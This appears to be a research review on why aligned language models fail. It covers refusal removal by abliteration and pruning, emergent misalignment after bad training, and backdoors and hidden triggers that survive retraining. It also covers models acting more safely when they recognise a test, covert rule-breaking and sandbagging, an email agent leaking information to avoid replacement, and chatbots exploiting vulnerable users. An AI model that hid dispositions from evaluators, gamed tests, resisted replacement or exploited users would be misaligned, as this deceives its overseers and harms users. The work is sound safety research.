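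Models that have become compliant also retain information about which requests are harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes three models from the Qwen and Llama families that researchers trained on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. Probes trained on their activations could still separate harmful requests from benign ones, scoring above 0.97 in the later layers, almost the same as before the harmful training.

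The link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it broke. This agrees with the earlier finding that a few hundred harmful examples barely change a model's harmfulness signal. The result is weaker evidence about what the models would do with that information, because the researchers trained a new probe for each version. A probe can find a distinction that the model no longer uses, and Kabir and Tiganj found compliant models that had largely lost the judgement that such requests are violations.

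### Emergent misalignment as erosion

If compliance leaves a model mostly harmless, the broad harm that follows training on insecure code needs another explanation. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that this training erodes earlier alignment and creates nothing new, so the model returns towards its base model. On this possible explanation, the harm would still be a failure of restraint, because the harmful answers would come from tendencies the model had before alignment.

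Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the ordinary assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code. He measured the probability each version assigned to a harmful answer, a wish to kill dangerous humans. The ordinary assistant gave it a much lower probability than the other two, which gave it very similar probabilities. When the versions continued "I wish I could", the ordinary assistant favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

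He then looked for the same return inside the model. At each layer he subtracted the base model's average activations on insecure code from the assistant's, which gave an *alignment direction* v. The position of any version along it is

s = (z · v) / ‖v‖,

where z is that version's activations. In the early layers the insecure-code model stayed close to the assistant, but in deeper layers it moved back towards the base model. Giordani considers this his strongest evidence.

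However, this measurement can't show that the model has returned to its base state. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, with the base model at (1, 0) and the assistant at (5, 0). Then v is (4, 0), and the two models score 1 and 5. An insecure-code model at (2, 6) scores 2, as if it had moved most of the way back to the base model. But it is about 6.1 from the base model, farther than the assistant, which is 4 away. The score measures the loss of what post-training added along v, but not anything new in other directions, such as a stronger toxic persona.

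Giordani also explains why damage from code might spread to conversation. He compared the main directions in which post-training had changed the model's activations on insecure code and on toxic answers. The second most important direction for code closely resembled the most important one for toxic answers. If the assistant avoids both kinds of harm through the same internal change, weakening that change for one would weaken it for the other.

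Several results fit this account. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more after training on insecure code, as one would expect if they had more alignment to lose. The correlation was −0.60 and remained after they controlled for model size. They caution that better-aligned models may simply react more strongly to any further training. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) report in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that harmless data can also produce some emergent misalignment, though much less than malicious data does. This would make sense if further training makes a model forget some of what it learned earlier.

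Base models are a problem for the erosion account because they have no assistant training to lose. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, two base models became significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, though each did so in only one of two runs. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the average difference was 1.82 points on a ten-point scale in the base version and 3.74 in the chat version. Erosion may explain some of the gap between the two versions, but it can't easily explain the misalignment in the base version.

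The helpful-only GPT-4o was not broadly misaligned until it was trained on bad advice. This is a problem for the view that harm is what remains once safety training is gone, since that view implies the model should have been broadly misaligned from the start. Giordani could reply that his "alignment" includes all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The helpful-only model had plenty of that training, and bad advice could have weakened its effects. This reply works, but it changes the diagnosis, because the model would then be losing its helpful character as a whole, not only its refusals.

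A defence that Kaczér and colleagues tested points the same way. They looked for ordinary training examples that would counteract emergent misalignment when mixed in with bad data. To find them, they scored each example by

(L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε),

where L_mis is how badly a group of misaligned models predicts the answer, on average per token, L_al is how badly an aligned model predicts it, and ε is a small constant that stops very low values of L_al from dominating. If the losses are 1.5 and 0.5, the score is about 2.

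Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, because the misaligned models often failed to refuse harmful requests. So emergent misalignment can damage refusals too, and the contrast between compliant and insecure-code models is one of degree. But mixing in many refusals made the trained models' answers to general questions less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered the refusals out. The remaining examples still protected against broad misalignment and gave the best overall results of all the defences compared, so what they preserved was not mainly the habit of refusing.

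Giordani's experiments show that the bad examples do more than erode a model's alignment. He compared insecure code given to users who had not asked for it with the same code given to users who had. Training on the requested code does not make models broadly misaligned. He measured how each example would change the assistant's parameters, and the changes tended to point in similar directions for examples of the same kind, but often in unrelated or opposing directions for examples of different kinds.

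This fits the claim that training selects a character at least as well as it fits erosion. Erosion describes the final state of some of these models fairly well, but selection better explains why certain examples produce it. Giordani does not present the analysis of training signals as definitive causal proof. Kaczér and colleagues describe a third explanation, that general misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment limited to one subject because it takes a smaller change to the model's parameters.

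### Suppressing the refusal direction

Training a model to comply always risks teaching it something else. Researchers can avoid this risk by acting directly on the direction in the model's activations tied to refusal. Two studies from 2026 measured what else changes when they do.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether models could still tell right from wrong. The models had to choose between moral judgements in 48 scenarios. The table gives their refusal rates on harmful requests and the share of scenarios they judged correctly.

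| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Correct judgements before | Correct judgements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

Suppressing the refusal direction changed moral judgement in OLMo and Qwen no more than suppressing random directions did. Llama got about seven more scenarios wrong, far outside the range for random directions, although it kept half of its refusals. At half strength, the intervention lowered Llama's judgement score by 8.3 points while its refusal rate was still 90%. Moral judgement is therefore nearly independent of refusal in some models but not all.

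Reblitz-Richardson traces the difference to what refusal depends on. He swapped activations between closely matched requests in OLMo and measured how much of the effect came through 16 directions that carry moral content. These directions accounted for 66% of the effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal, which depended mostly on a narrower signal of harm. In Llama, at an earlier layer, they accounted for 79% of the effect on moral judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals evidently draw on much of the same content as its moral judgements, so interfering with one damages the other.

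Reblitz-Richardson also used the saved copies of OLMo to see when the moral and refusal directions formed. The moral directions were essentially complete by the end of pretraining, and post-training only rotated them. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so most of it formed in post-training. A model that lost all its refusals could still have the moral knowledge it acquired in pretraining.

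A malicious model could still score perfectly on the 48 scenarios, because they test whether a model knows right from wrong, not whether it prefers what is right. The test rules out one way that losing refusals could make a model dangerous, by damaging its moral understanding, and only for OLMo and Qwen. Interfering with the refusal direction also doesn't always remove refusals. A different intervention on the same direction in OLMo changed about half of its decisions and raised the refusal rate from 62% to 78%.

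The other study, *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), looked at decisions rather than knowledge. It compared Gemma and Qwen models with publicly available versions that had their refusal direction removed. Each of the four models used the same analysts' notes to predict whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall. They did this five times for each of 18 weeks, making 21,600 decisions in total. The original models never refused the task.

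The modified models were more optimistic than the originals. They predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. Both also used fewer words of doubt when they had to criticise their own decisions. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

Fafuła argues that these changes are side effects rather than disinhibition. The task involved no refusals, so nothing was holding back an underlying opinion, and releasing a hidden tendency should have moved confidence the same way in both families. The confidence argument is weak because Gemma's change, though statistically clear, is tiny. The refusal direction may also carry some general caution that affects decisions without causing a refusal. If so, removing it would make a model bolder in tasks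 unrelated to harm.

The study also tested only two modified models, both from one publisher whose exact method is not fully public, and only one task, stock prediction in Polish. Fafuła discarded and repeated one set of runs after finding that a modified model came with a faulty prompt format. Still, the results show that a model without its refusal direction can behave differently from the original even on tasks where refusal plays no visible part. If such a model did something harmful unprompted, that could be a side effect of removing the direction rather than something that refusals had been restraining.

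Neither study tested its modified models on open questions like Wang and colleagues' 44 prompts, so neither measured unrequested harm. The best evidence on that still comes from models that developers trained to answer. The GPT-4o results are evidence against a general harmful disposition behind the model's refusals, and they show that a small amount of bad training data can make a model broadly harmful whether or not it has learned to refuse. They don't rule out narrower tendencies, such as the one behind the advice about suicide. To test whether safety training had been suppressing that tendency, researchers would have to remove the restraint without rewarding the model for answering, then ask the same harmless questions.

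## Whether repairing one failure repairs the other

Harmful compliance, such as writing burglary instructions on request, and broad unrequested harm, such as suggesting a bank robbery to someone short of money, may have one cause. If they do, a repair for either should reduce both. But a repair that reduces both is limited evidence of a shared cause, because it may be acting on two causes at once. A narrow repair that nearly eliminates one failure and leaves the other in place would be more informative.

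### Deleting the parameters behind harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues came closest to such a repair by deleting a tiny share of a model's parameters. To choose them, they took 412 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured how much each parameter helped the model produce those answers. The loss L is the negative log-probability of the answer, so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to give it. The importance score of a parameter W is

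I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W,

averaged over the examples. The derivative ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss rises as W increases. Deleting a parameter means setting it to zero, which changes the loss by roughly −I(W).

Suppose the parameter W is 0.5. If the derivative is −0.2, the score is −0.1, and deleting W raises the loss by about 0.1, so the parameter was helping to produce the harmful answer. If the derivative is 0.2, the score is 0.1, and deleting it makes the harmful answer more likely. Orgad and colleagues therefore deleted only parameters with negative scores.

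A parameter might help with harmful answers simply because it helps with all writing. To protect such parameters, the researchers also scored the model on harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, since a large effect in either direction matters there. The set they deleted was

S = S_harm(q) − S_harmless(p),

where S_harm(q) is the fraction q of parameters that contribute most to harmful answers, and S_harmless(p) is the fraction p that matter most for harmless ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. After the subtraction, roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters remained to be deleted, or at most about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

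A pruned model might look safer only because it refuses more. Orgad and colleagues tested this by disabling the model's refusals and supplying the opening of a harmful answer. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for willingness and usefulness. Pruning cut Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04 when they supplied the opening but left refusals intact. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 when they also disabled refusals, on a separate set of requests. This suggests that part of the protection in the first test came from refusal, but a large part did not. When the pruned models could not refuse, they often produced incoherent text, much as models with circuit breakers do.

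Deleting parameters chosen using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had removed examples that overlapped between categories. Deleting random parameters of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. When they used the method to delete factual knowledge, harmful answers also declined, so it can't isolate every ability.

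However, pruning worsened the models' responses to questions near the boundary of what they refuse. Llama refused 2.3% of harmless questions about financial advice before pruning and 70.1% afterwards. Qwen2.5-14B still answered most of them, but apologised first in 73.0% of cases.

### Recognition survives, and so does the knowledge

The pruned Llama still labeled harmful requests as harmful, and its explanations of why scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before pruning. But it became less accurate at recognizing harm, labeling 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. The researchers had to supply the start of each reply to get these measurements, because the pruned model otherwise refused even to explain what was wrong with a request.

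Conversely, when Orgad and colleagues deleted parameters that suppress harmful answers, the models stopped refusing but could still write harmful text. Refusal was also easier to locate. Deleting refusal parameters from five to seven neighbouring layers removed refusals as effectively as deleting them throughout the model, but no similarly short stretch of layers accounted for harmful answers.

Training on 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' harmful answers, but some of the new answers looked harmful and lacked substance. When asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the original model produced a full specification after this training, while the pruned one gave only a name and a one-sentence description. Like circuit breakers, pruning had mostly stopped the models from producing harmful answers and left the knowledge in place.

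### What alignment training changes

Orgad and colleagues used the saved copies of OLMo-3-7B to see when harmful answers became separable from other abilities. The table shows how much pruning reduced harm with refusals disabled, when the model could lose at most ten percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions.

| Last stage of training | Harm score before pruning | Reduction from pruning |
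|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 0.60 | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.64 | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 95.6% |

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Before that stage, pruning worked mainly by strengthening refusal, and it helped less when the model could not refuse. From that stage on, pruning could impair the harmful answers themselves. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, resembled OLMo before preference optimisation, with a reduction of 39.7%.

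Alignment training seems to gather what harmful answers depend on into a small set of parameters, which suggests that safety training does more than add refusals to an otherwise unchanged model. Preference optimisation may have this effect because it directly lowers the probability of the worse answer, whereas imitation only raises the probability of a good one. Orgad and colleagues did not isolate the cause, however, and longer training of any kind might have contributed. Harm scores before pruning were about the same at every stage of training, so alignment training had reorganised the ability to give harmful answers without reducing it.

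### A different set of parameters for emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They trained a model on 5,000 examples of bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance and collected its answers to 1,000 further prompts on the same subject. They used those answers to choose which parameters to delete from the original model, then trained the pruned model on the same bad advice. To measure emergent misalignment, they counted only harmful answers unrelated to that subject.

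Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every model and subject tested. In most cases it also worked when the pruned parameters were chosen using one subject and the harmful training was on another. The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the training subject as well as the unpruned models did, but the harm spread less to other subjects. After training on reckless advice about extreme sports, an unpruned Qwen2.5-14B told a user who wanted to make a quick buck to sell counterfeit goods with fake reviews. The pruned version suggested buying cheap items and reselling them.

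In the key comparison, the researchers deleted the parameters for harmful answers before giving the models the same bad training. The deletion sharply reduced harmful compliance, but emergent misalignment, the tendency to cause broad, unrequested harm, fell only occasionally and by much less. This is what one would expect if the two failures depend largely on different parts of the model.

Another possible explanation is that the 5,000 examples of bad advice rebuilt whatever the pruning for harmful answers had removed, since thirty harmful examples were enough to undo most of that pruning. The pruning for emergent misalignment survived the same 5,000 examples, which shows that bad training doesn't always undo a deletion, but a model may recover more easily from one deletion than from the other. Pruning a model that is already misaligned and testing it without further training would help test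 this explanation.

Emergent misalignment may not have a single cause either. The three training sets all consisted of bad advice, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes a test on two versions of Olmo-3.1-32B, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code. Removing the medical version's misalignment direction made it less misaligned, but removing the direction taken from the code version made it more misaligned. Since a repair for one case of emergent misalignment can fail on another, it is less surprising that a repair for harmful compliance fails to fix emergent misalignment.

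### Refusal steering and misaligned behaviour

The main contrary evidence comes from strengthening refusal in an ordinary model. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) added a refusal direction to the activations of Qwen3.5-4B as it generated text. An automated auditor then tested the model in conversations covering ten scenarios for each of six kinds of bad behaviour, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, where higher is worse.

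| Behaviour | Ordinary model | With refusal steering |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging a user's delusions | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Deferring to a user against better judgement | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Evading instructions | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Helping with cyber, biological or chemical harm | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Giving reasoning that misrepresents how it reached an answer | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Protecting itself | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The last two changes, in self-protection and misleading reasoning, are within the margin of error, so steering made no clear difference there. Neither behaviour involves a request that the model could refuse. Two of the largest improvements, however, came in behaviours where the model goes along with a user, and declining to go along is close to refusing a request.

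However, another test involved harm that nobody had requested. The model worked as an email agent and could leak embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid replacement. Refusal steering lowered the rate of leaks from 39.3% of runs to about 8%. This is good evidence that a repair aimed at harmful compliance can reduce some unrequested harm.

Steering may work by making the model more reluctant in general. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering along any of several refusal directions made models refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. Lowet and Kurzeja likewise found that refusals rose by about 10 points on one set of harmless prompts. But the steered model used tools almost as well as before (a drop of 0.9 points), so it had not simply stopped acting. A broad caution in alarming situations, whether or not anyone makes a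 request, would explain both the leaks and the unnecessary refusals.

Lowet and Kurzeja's own repair targets character. They trained small sets of added parameters on advice and stories that reflect Anthropic's constitution for Claude, with no harmful requests or jailbreaks in the data. They then subtracted the effect of similar training on a handbook about careful work that contained no ethics. This method cut leaking to a few per cent and raised the rate at which the model resisted multi-turn jailbreaks by about 30 points. In the version that acts on activations, the learned directions were at right angles to the refusal direction, so the benefit seems to come from something other than stronger refusal.

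A fall in leaking may reflect weaker tool use, because a leak counts only if the model carries it out with a tool. When Lowet and Kurzeja applied one version of the handbook training alone, leaking fell by about 24 points, although the model had learned nothing about ethics and had become easier to jailbreak. Its tool-use score also fell, by 33.4 points, so it may have leaked less because it had become worse at sending emails. With the handbook's effect subtracted, the constitution-trained versions lost between 7 and 18 points on the same tool-use test, and some of their improvement could have the same explanation. Refusal steering barely affected tool use, so its result on leaking is more convincing.

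Even so, Lowet and Kurzeja tested ordinary models, not models made broadly harmful by bad training. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead removed refusals on one narrow subject and found that alignment worsened in other areas. Adding ordinary training examples from those areas largely restored alignment there, while the model continued to refuse less on the original subject. This supports a link between the two failures only if the damage in other areas included unrequested harm. If it consisted only of further lost refusals, harmful compliance had merely spread to other subjects.

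### Less flattery, about the same refusal

Researchers can also test whether changing a trait changes refusal by targeting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and endorse whatever they want. A model might help a burglar because it is too eager to please. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this idea on three Qwen3.5 models by limiting how much sycophancy each one learned from sycophantic examples.

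The researchers first found an internal feature that was more active in sycophantic answers than in independent ones. During training, they steered the model along this feature's direction, which pushed it towards sycophantic answers, so its parameters had to change less to produce them. They then removed the steering and tested the model. In the largest model, sycophancy was 62.0% lower than after the same training without steering, a drop of 53.5 percentage points. Refusal of harmful requests rose by only 2.1%, or 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points, but refusal also fell, by 7.1 points. Adding random directions could improve refusal just as much, so the small gain in the largest model may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

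The result changed when Wang, Zou and Wu added pressure to each harmful request, in a sentence that appealed to trust, praise or disappointment. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had lowered refusal of these requests by 27.7 points in the largest model, and the intervention recovered about 95% of the loss. The two smaller models also improved, although the researchers selected which trained versions to report and describe some of the training recipes as exploratory. A change in character can therefore strengthen refusal when a request works by appealing to the trait that changed, but a less sycophantic model has no extra reason to decline a plain request for burglary instructions.

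### Safety training before a faulty reward

Reinforcement learning provides a different kind of evidence because it can make an initially well-behaved model harmful. Wang and colleagues found that a faulty reward made helpful-only models more misaligned than safety-trained ones. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied this in 11 open chat models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned only from its own answers, which a simulated user rated for satisfaction. Half of the users wanted short-sighted validation. A trained chatbot replied "Go for it!" when one of them, an aspiring fashion model, asked whether to start smoking to stay thin.

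The researchers measured exploitation as how much more a model encouraged harm among vulnerable users than among others. In a setting called Therapy Talk, the instructions gave the chatbot a therapeutic role and described the user's vulnerability. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less there, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. In Action Advice, an ordinary chatbot had to infer from a user's writing that they wanted validation. Larger models exploited these users more (0.81), as they did in a setting about political opinions (0.72).

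Eshuijs and colleagues then changed Action Advice step by step. When they gave the chatbot a therapeutic role, exploitation no longer increased with model size. The correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk only after they also stated the user's vulnerability and removed the clues in the writing style. Larger models seem better both at heeding an explicit warning and at exploiting a subtle cue.

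The reversal concerns model size. The evidence on safety training itself comes from only one setting, Therapy Talk, where two base models with about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit users roughly as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models as large as the base models learned to do so very little. This suggests that safety training protected them, although they had also received other assistant training that base models lack. Eshuijs and colleagues did not compare base and chat models in the other two settings, so their results don't establish that safety training makes a model worse there.

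Resistance to jailbreaks hardly predicted which models would become exploitative (correlations of −0.09, 0.07 and 0.21 across the three settings). This is more direct evidence on whether the two failures share a cause. Eleven models are too few to exclude a moderate relationship, but a single cause should have produced a fairly strong one. Resistance to sycophancy on a standard test did predict less exploitation in Action Advice (correlation of −0.87), but not in Therapy Talk. As in the experiment with user pressure, resistance to sycophancy mattered most where the harm depended on pleasing the user.

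### Separate causes and a common restraint

The evidence best fits the view that the two failures arise in partly different ways but that some of the same safeguards can restrain both. If the pruning results hold up, writing harmful instructions on request and volunteering harm after bad training depend on largely different parameters. Caution can limit both, which would explain why refusal steering reduced leaks that nobody had requested. Safety training can also limit both by making harmful answers rarer in the first place.

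The case for separate causes is somewhat stronger because its evidence comes from narrow interventions. Deleting the parameters for harmful answers targeted one failure and left the other mostly unchanged. Constitution training changes many things, so its success against both jailbreaks and leaks could reflect one cause or two. The refusal steering result is the hardest to reconcile with completely separate causes, but it comes from a small model with no emergent misalignment, and the steering did not reduce every kind of unrequested harm.

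Applying refusal steering to a model trained on bad advice would directly test the overlap between the two failures. If the GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice stopped recommending robberies but still gave useful answers about money, the added caution would be restraining the harmful behavior that had spread from its training. If it refused to discuss money at all, the steering would have hidden the problem and made the model less useful.

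## Whether retraining removes a planted disposition or hides it

A model that suggests no robberies after a repair may have lost the tendency, or it may still have it in situations that nobody tested. An ordinary chatbot may never have had it. Researchers can rule out this last possibility by deliberately training a harmful tendency, called a *planted disposition*, into a model. They then know that the model had the tendency before the repair and which examples produced it, and they can compare the repaired model with one that never saw those examples.

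Retraining has removed a disposition if the harmful behavior is no easier to bring out than in a model that never had the disposition. It has only hidden the disposition if a cue in the prompt, a little further training or a small change to the model's activations brings the behavior back. No finite set of tests can prove that a disposition is gone, though a single cue that brings the behavior back proves that it is hidden.

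### Backdoors and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known early test, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The behaviour could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that adversarial training could even strengthen it. A likely reason such backdoors persist is that safety training without the trigger puts little pressure on a model to change what it does when the trigger appears.

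Latent adversarial training might avoid this problem, because an attacker that disturbs the model's activations may bring out the harmful behaviour even when the trigger is unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully after certain keywords. They used preference optimisation to train the models to favour harmless answers over harmful ones, with and without the attacker. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

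In one model, the average score with the trigger was −12.9 before the repair, −8.7 after preference optimisation alone and 2.7 after preference optimisation with the attacker. In another, preference optimisation alone strengthened the backdoor. Adding the attacker made a large difference every time, but the trigger still had some effect. After the repair with the attacker, the first model scored 4.3 without the trigger and 2.7 with it. In the least successful repair, the scores were 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it.

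Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method, latent adversarial training, solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they tested it on keyword backdoors in models with under 10 billion parameters, not on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They also say they have not confirmed that it removes the mechanism behind the behaviour, and their experiments on forgetting give some reason to doubt that it does. They trained models to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples. This recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance after latent adversarial training, compared with 74.7% after ordinary methods.

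### A few hundred good examples

Emergent misalignment at first seemed much easier to remove. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps. The paper gives the number of examples used as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but both are small compared with the original 6,000. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

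Wang and colleagues also found that the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, a sign that this repair was incomplete. They suggest that good examples from another subject mainly stop the harm from spreading and do less to reverse the original training. They also caution that such light retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

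*Conditional misalignment* tested the same kind of repair with more data and different prompts. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Both models then gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers then repeated the questions with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) requiring answers inside a code template. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the template.

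Only about one answer in 240 was still misaligned, and all of these came from two of the eight questions. The retraining had evidently removed most of the harm that this test could detect. But GPT-4o without any of this training gave no misaligned answers under the same instructions, so some of the planted disposition remained. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, and so did the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, even after about 43,000 good examples.

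The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single dataset. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers with and without cues from the training data.

| Training | Model | Standard questions | With cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
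| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversation | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversation | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

Even with the cues present, GPT-4o trained on mixed data gave fewer misaligned answers than GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, which gives them about 65% of the time in a coding context. But cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly changed GPT-4o's rate with the cues. The last row also qualifies an earlier finding that training on insecure code does no broad harm when the users in the data ask for it. The GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers when a question came with a note about preparing class materials, much like the notes in their training data, but not without one.

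The cue can be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient, and every poisonous recipe was for fish or seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The harm was not limited to recipes, so the model had learned a broad disposition that appeared only when the prompt involved fishing or the sea.

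*Conditional misalignment* proposes that a model can fit bad examples by changing its behaviour everywhere or only where certain features appear. Good examples counteract the general change because they show the model behaving well in ordinary situations. They counteract the narrower change much less if they never contain those features.

How dangerous the result is depends on how often users supply the cue. If a share s of prompts contain it, the overall rate of misaligned answers is

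s · c + (1 − s) · u,

where c is the rate with the cue and u the rate without it. Take c as 22.3% and u as 0. If 1% of prompts contain the cue, the overall rate is about 0.2%, which a developer could easily miss. In a coding product whose standing instructions always include such a template, it would be 22.3%.

### Safe in conversation, harmful with tools

The same thing can happen when nobody designs a cue. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that became more broadly misaligned because they had learned to cheat on their training tasks to get a high score. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training on chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model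 acted with tools.

Here the cue was a whole type of task. The safety training had covered conversations, and the models behaved well in them. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in the training of the Claude 4 models.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations unlike the training. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. When the researchers applied the training to a model with a planted hidden goal, the model largely stopped pursuing that goal, but further probing still uncovered misbehaviour.

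The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of this, and more when they made it less aware. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model takes covert actions 15% of the time when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 0.8 · 15%, or 12%. If training only raises the share of tests it recognises to 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.05 · 15%, or about 0.8%. The developer would see a drop of more than 90%, although the model would behave exactly as before in real use.

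Test recognition explains the fish experiment poorly, because a question about making quick money looks equally like a test with or without the maritime setting. Test recognition is a more serious problem for simulated workplaces, where a capable model can detect that a scenario is too neat.

### Inoculation prompting

Since retraining can leave traces, developers may do better to stop the disposition from forming. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the training examples that show it, then leave the instruction out after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, GPT-4.1 picked up both habits from these examples. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained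 model answered other questions in English, but often still in capitals.

Tan and colleagues think this works because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. By the earlier formula, the push from copying an example is 1 − p, so a model that would write a certain flaw into a program with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. If an instruction asks for flaws and raises the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. Most of the increase in probability then comes from the instruction, which the developer removes after training.

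The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, one of which contained nothing malicious, only odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset, such as writing insecure code. An instruction describing a model that writes code, without mentioning flaws, gave no protection. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training, the better it suppresses that behaviour afterwards.

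However, the model may learn to connect the bad behaviour with the instruction. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could make it broadly misaligned again. *Conditional misalignment* found that harmless instructions could do the same, including one to be direct and honest. The paper also cites a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the instructions that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use became the strongest triggers for it.

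In one experiment, the hidden behaviour was stronger than the original. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching the biography of Adolf Hitler, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. Seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent. The rate was close to 100% when it was present, and still substantial when the models were told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt left a much narrower trigger, so these results depend heavily on wording.

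Inoculation leaves less misalignment hidden when a model learns from its own answers. *Conditional misalignment* tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact inoculation instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Instructions similar or opposite to the inoculation instruction no longer had any effect after GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers. Including written reasoning in the training examples seemed to help too. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% in an experiment without reasoning and 3.1% with it. The reasoning itself accounts for only part of that drop, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the empty markers around it.

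These results may explain why inoculation worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models learned by reinforcement from their own reasoned answers. It reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

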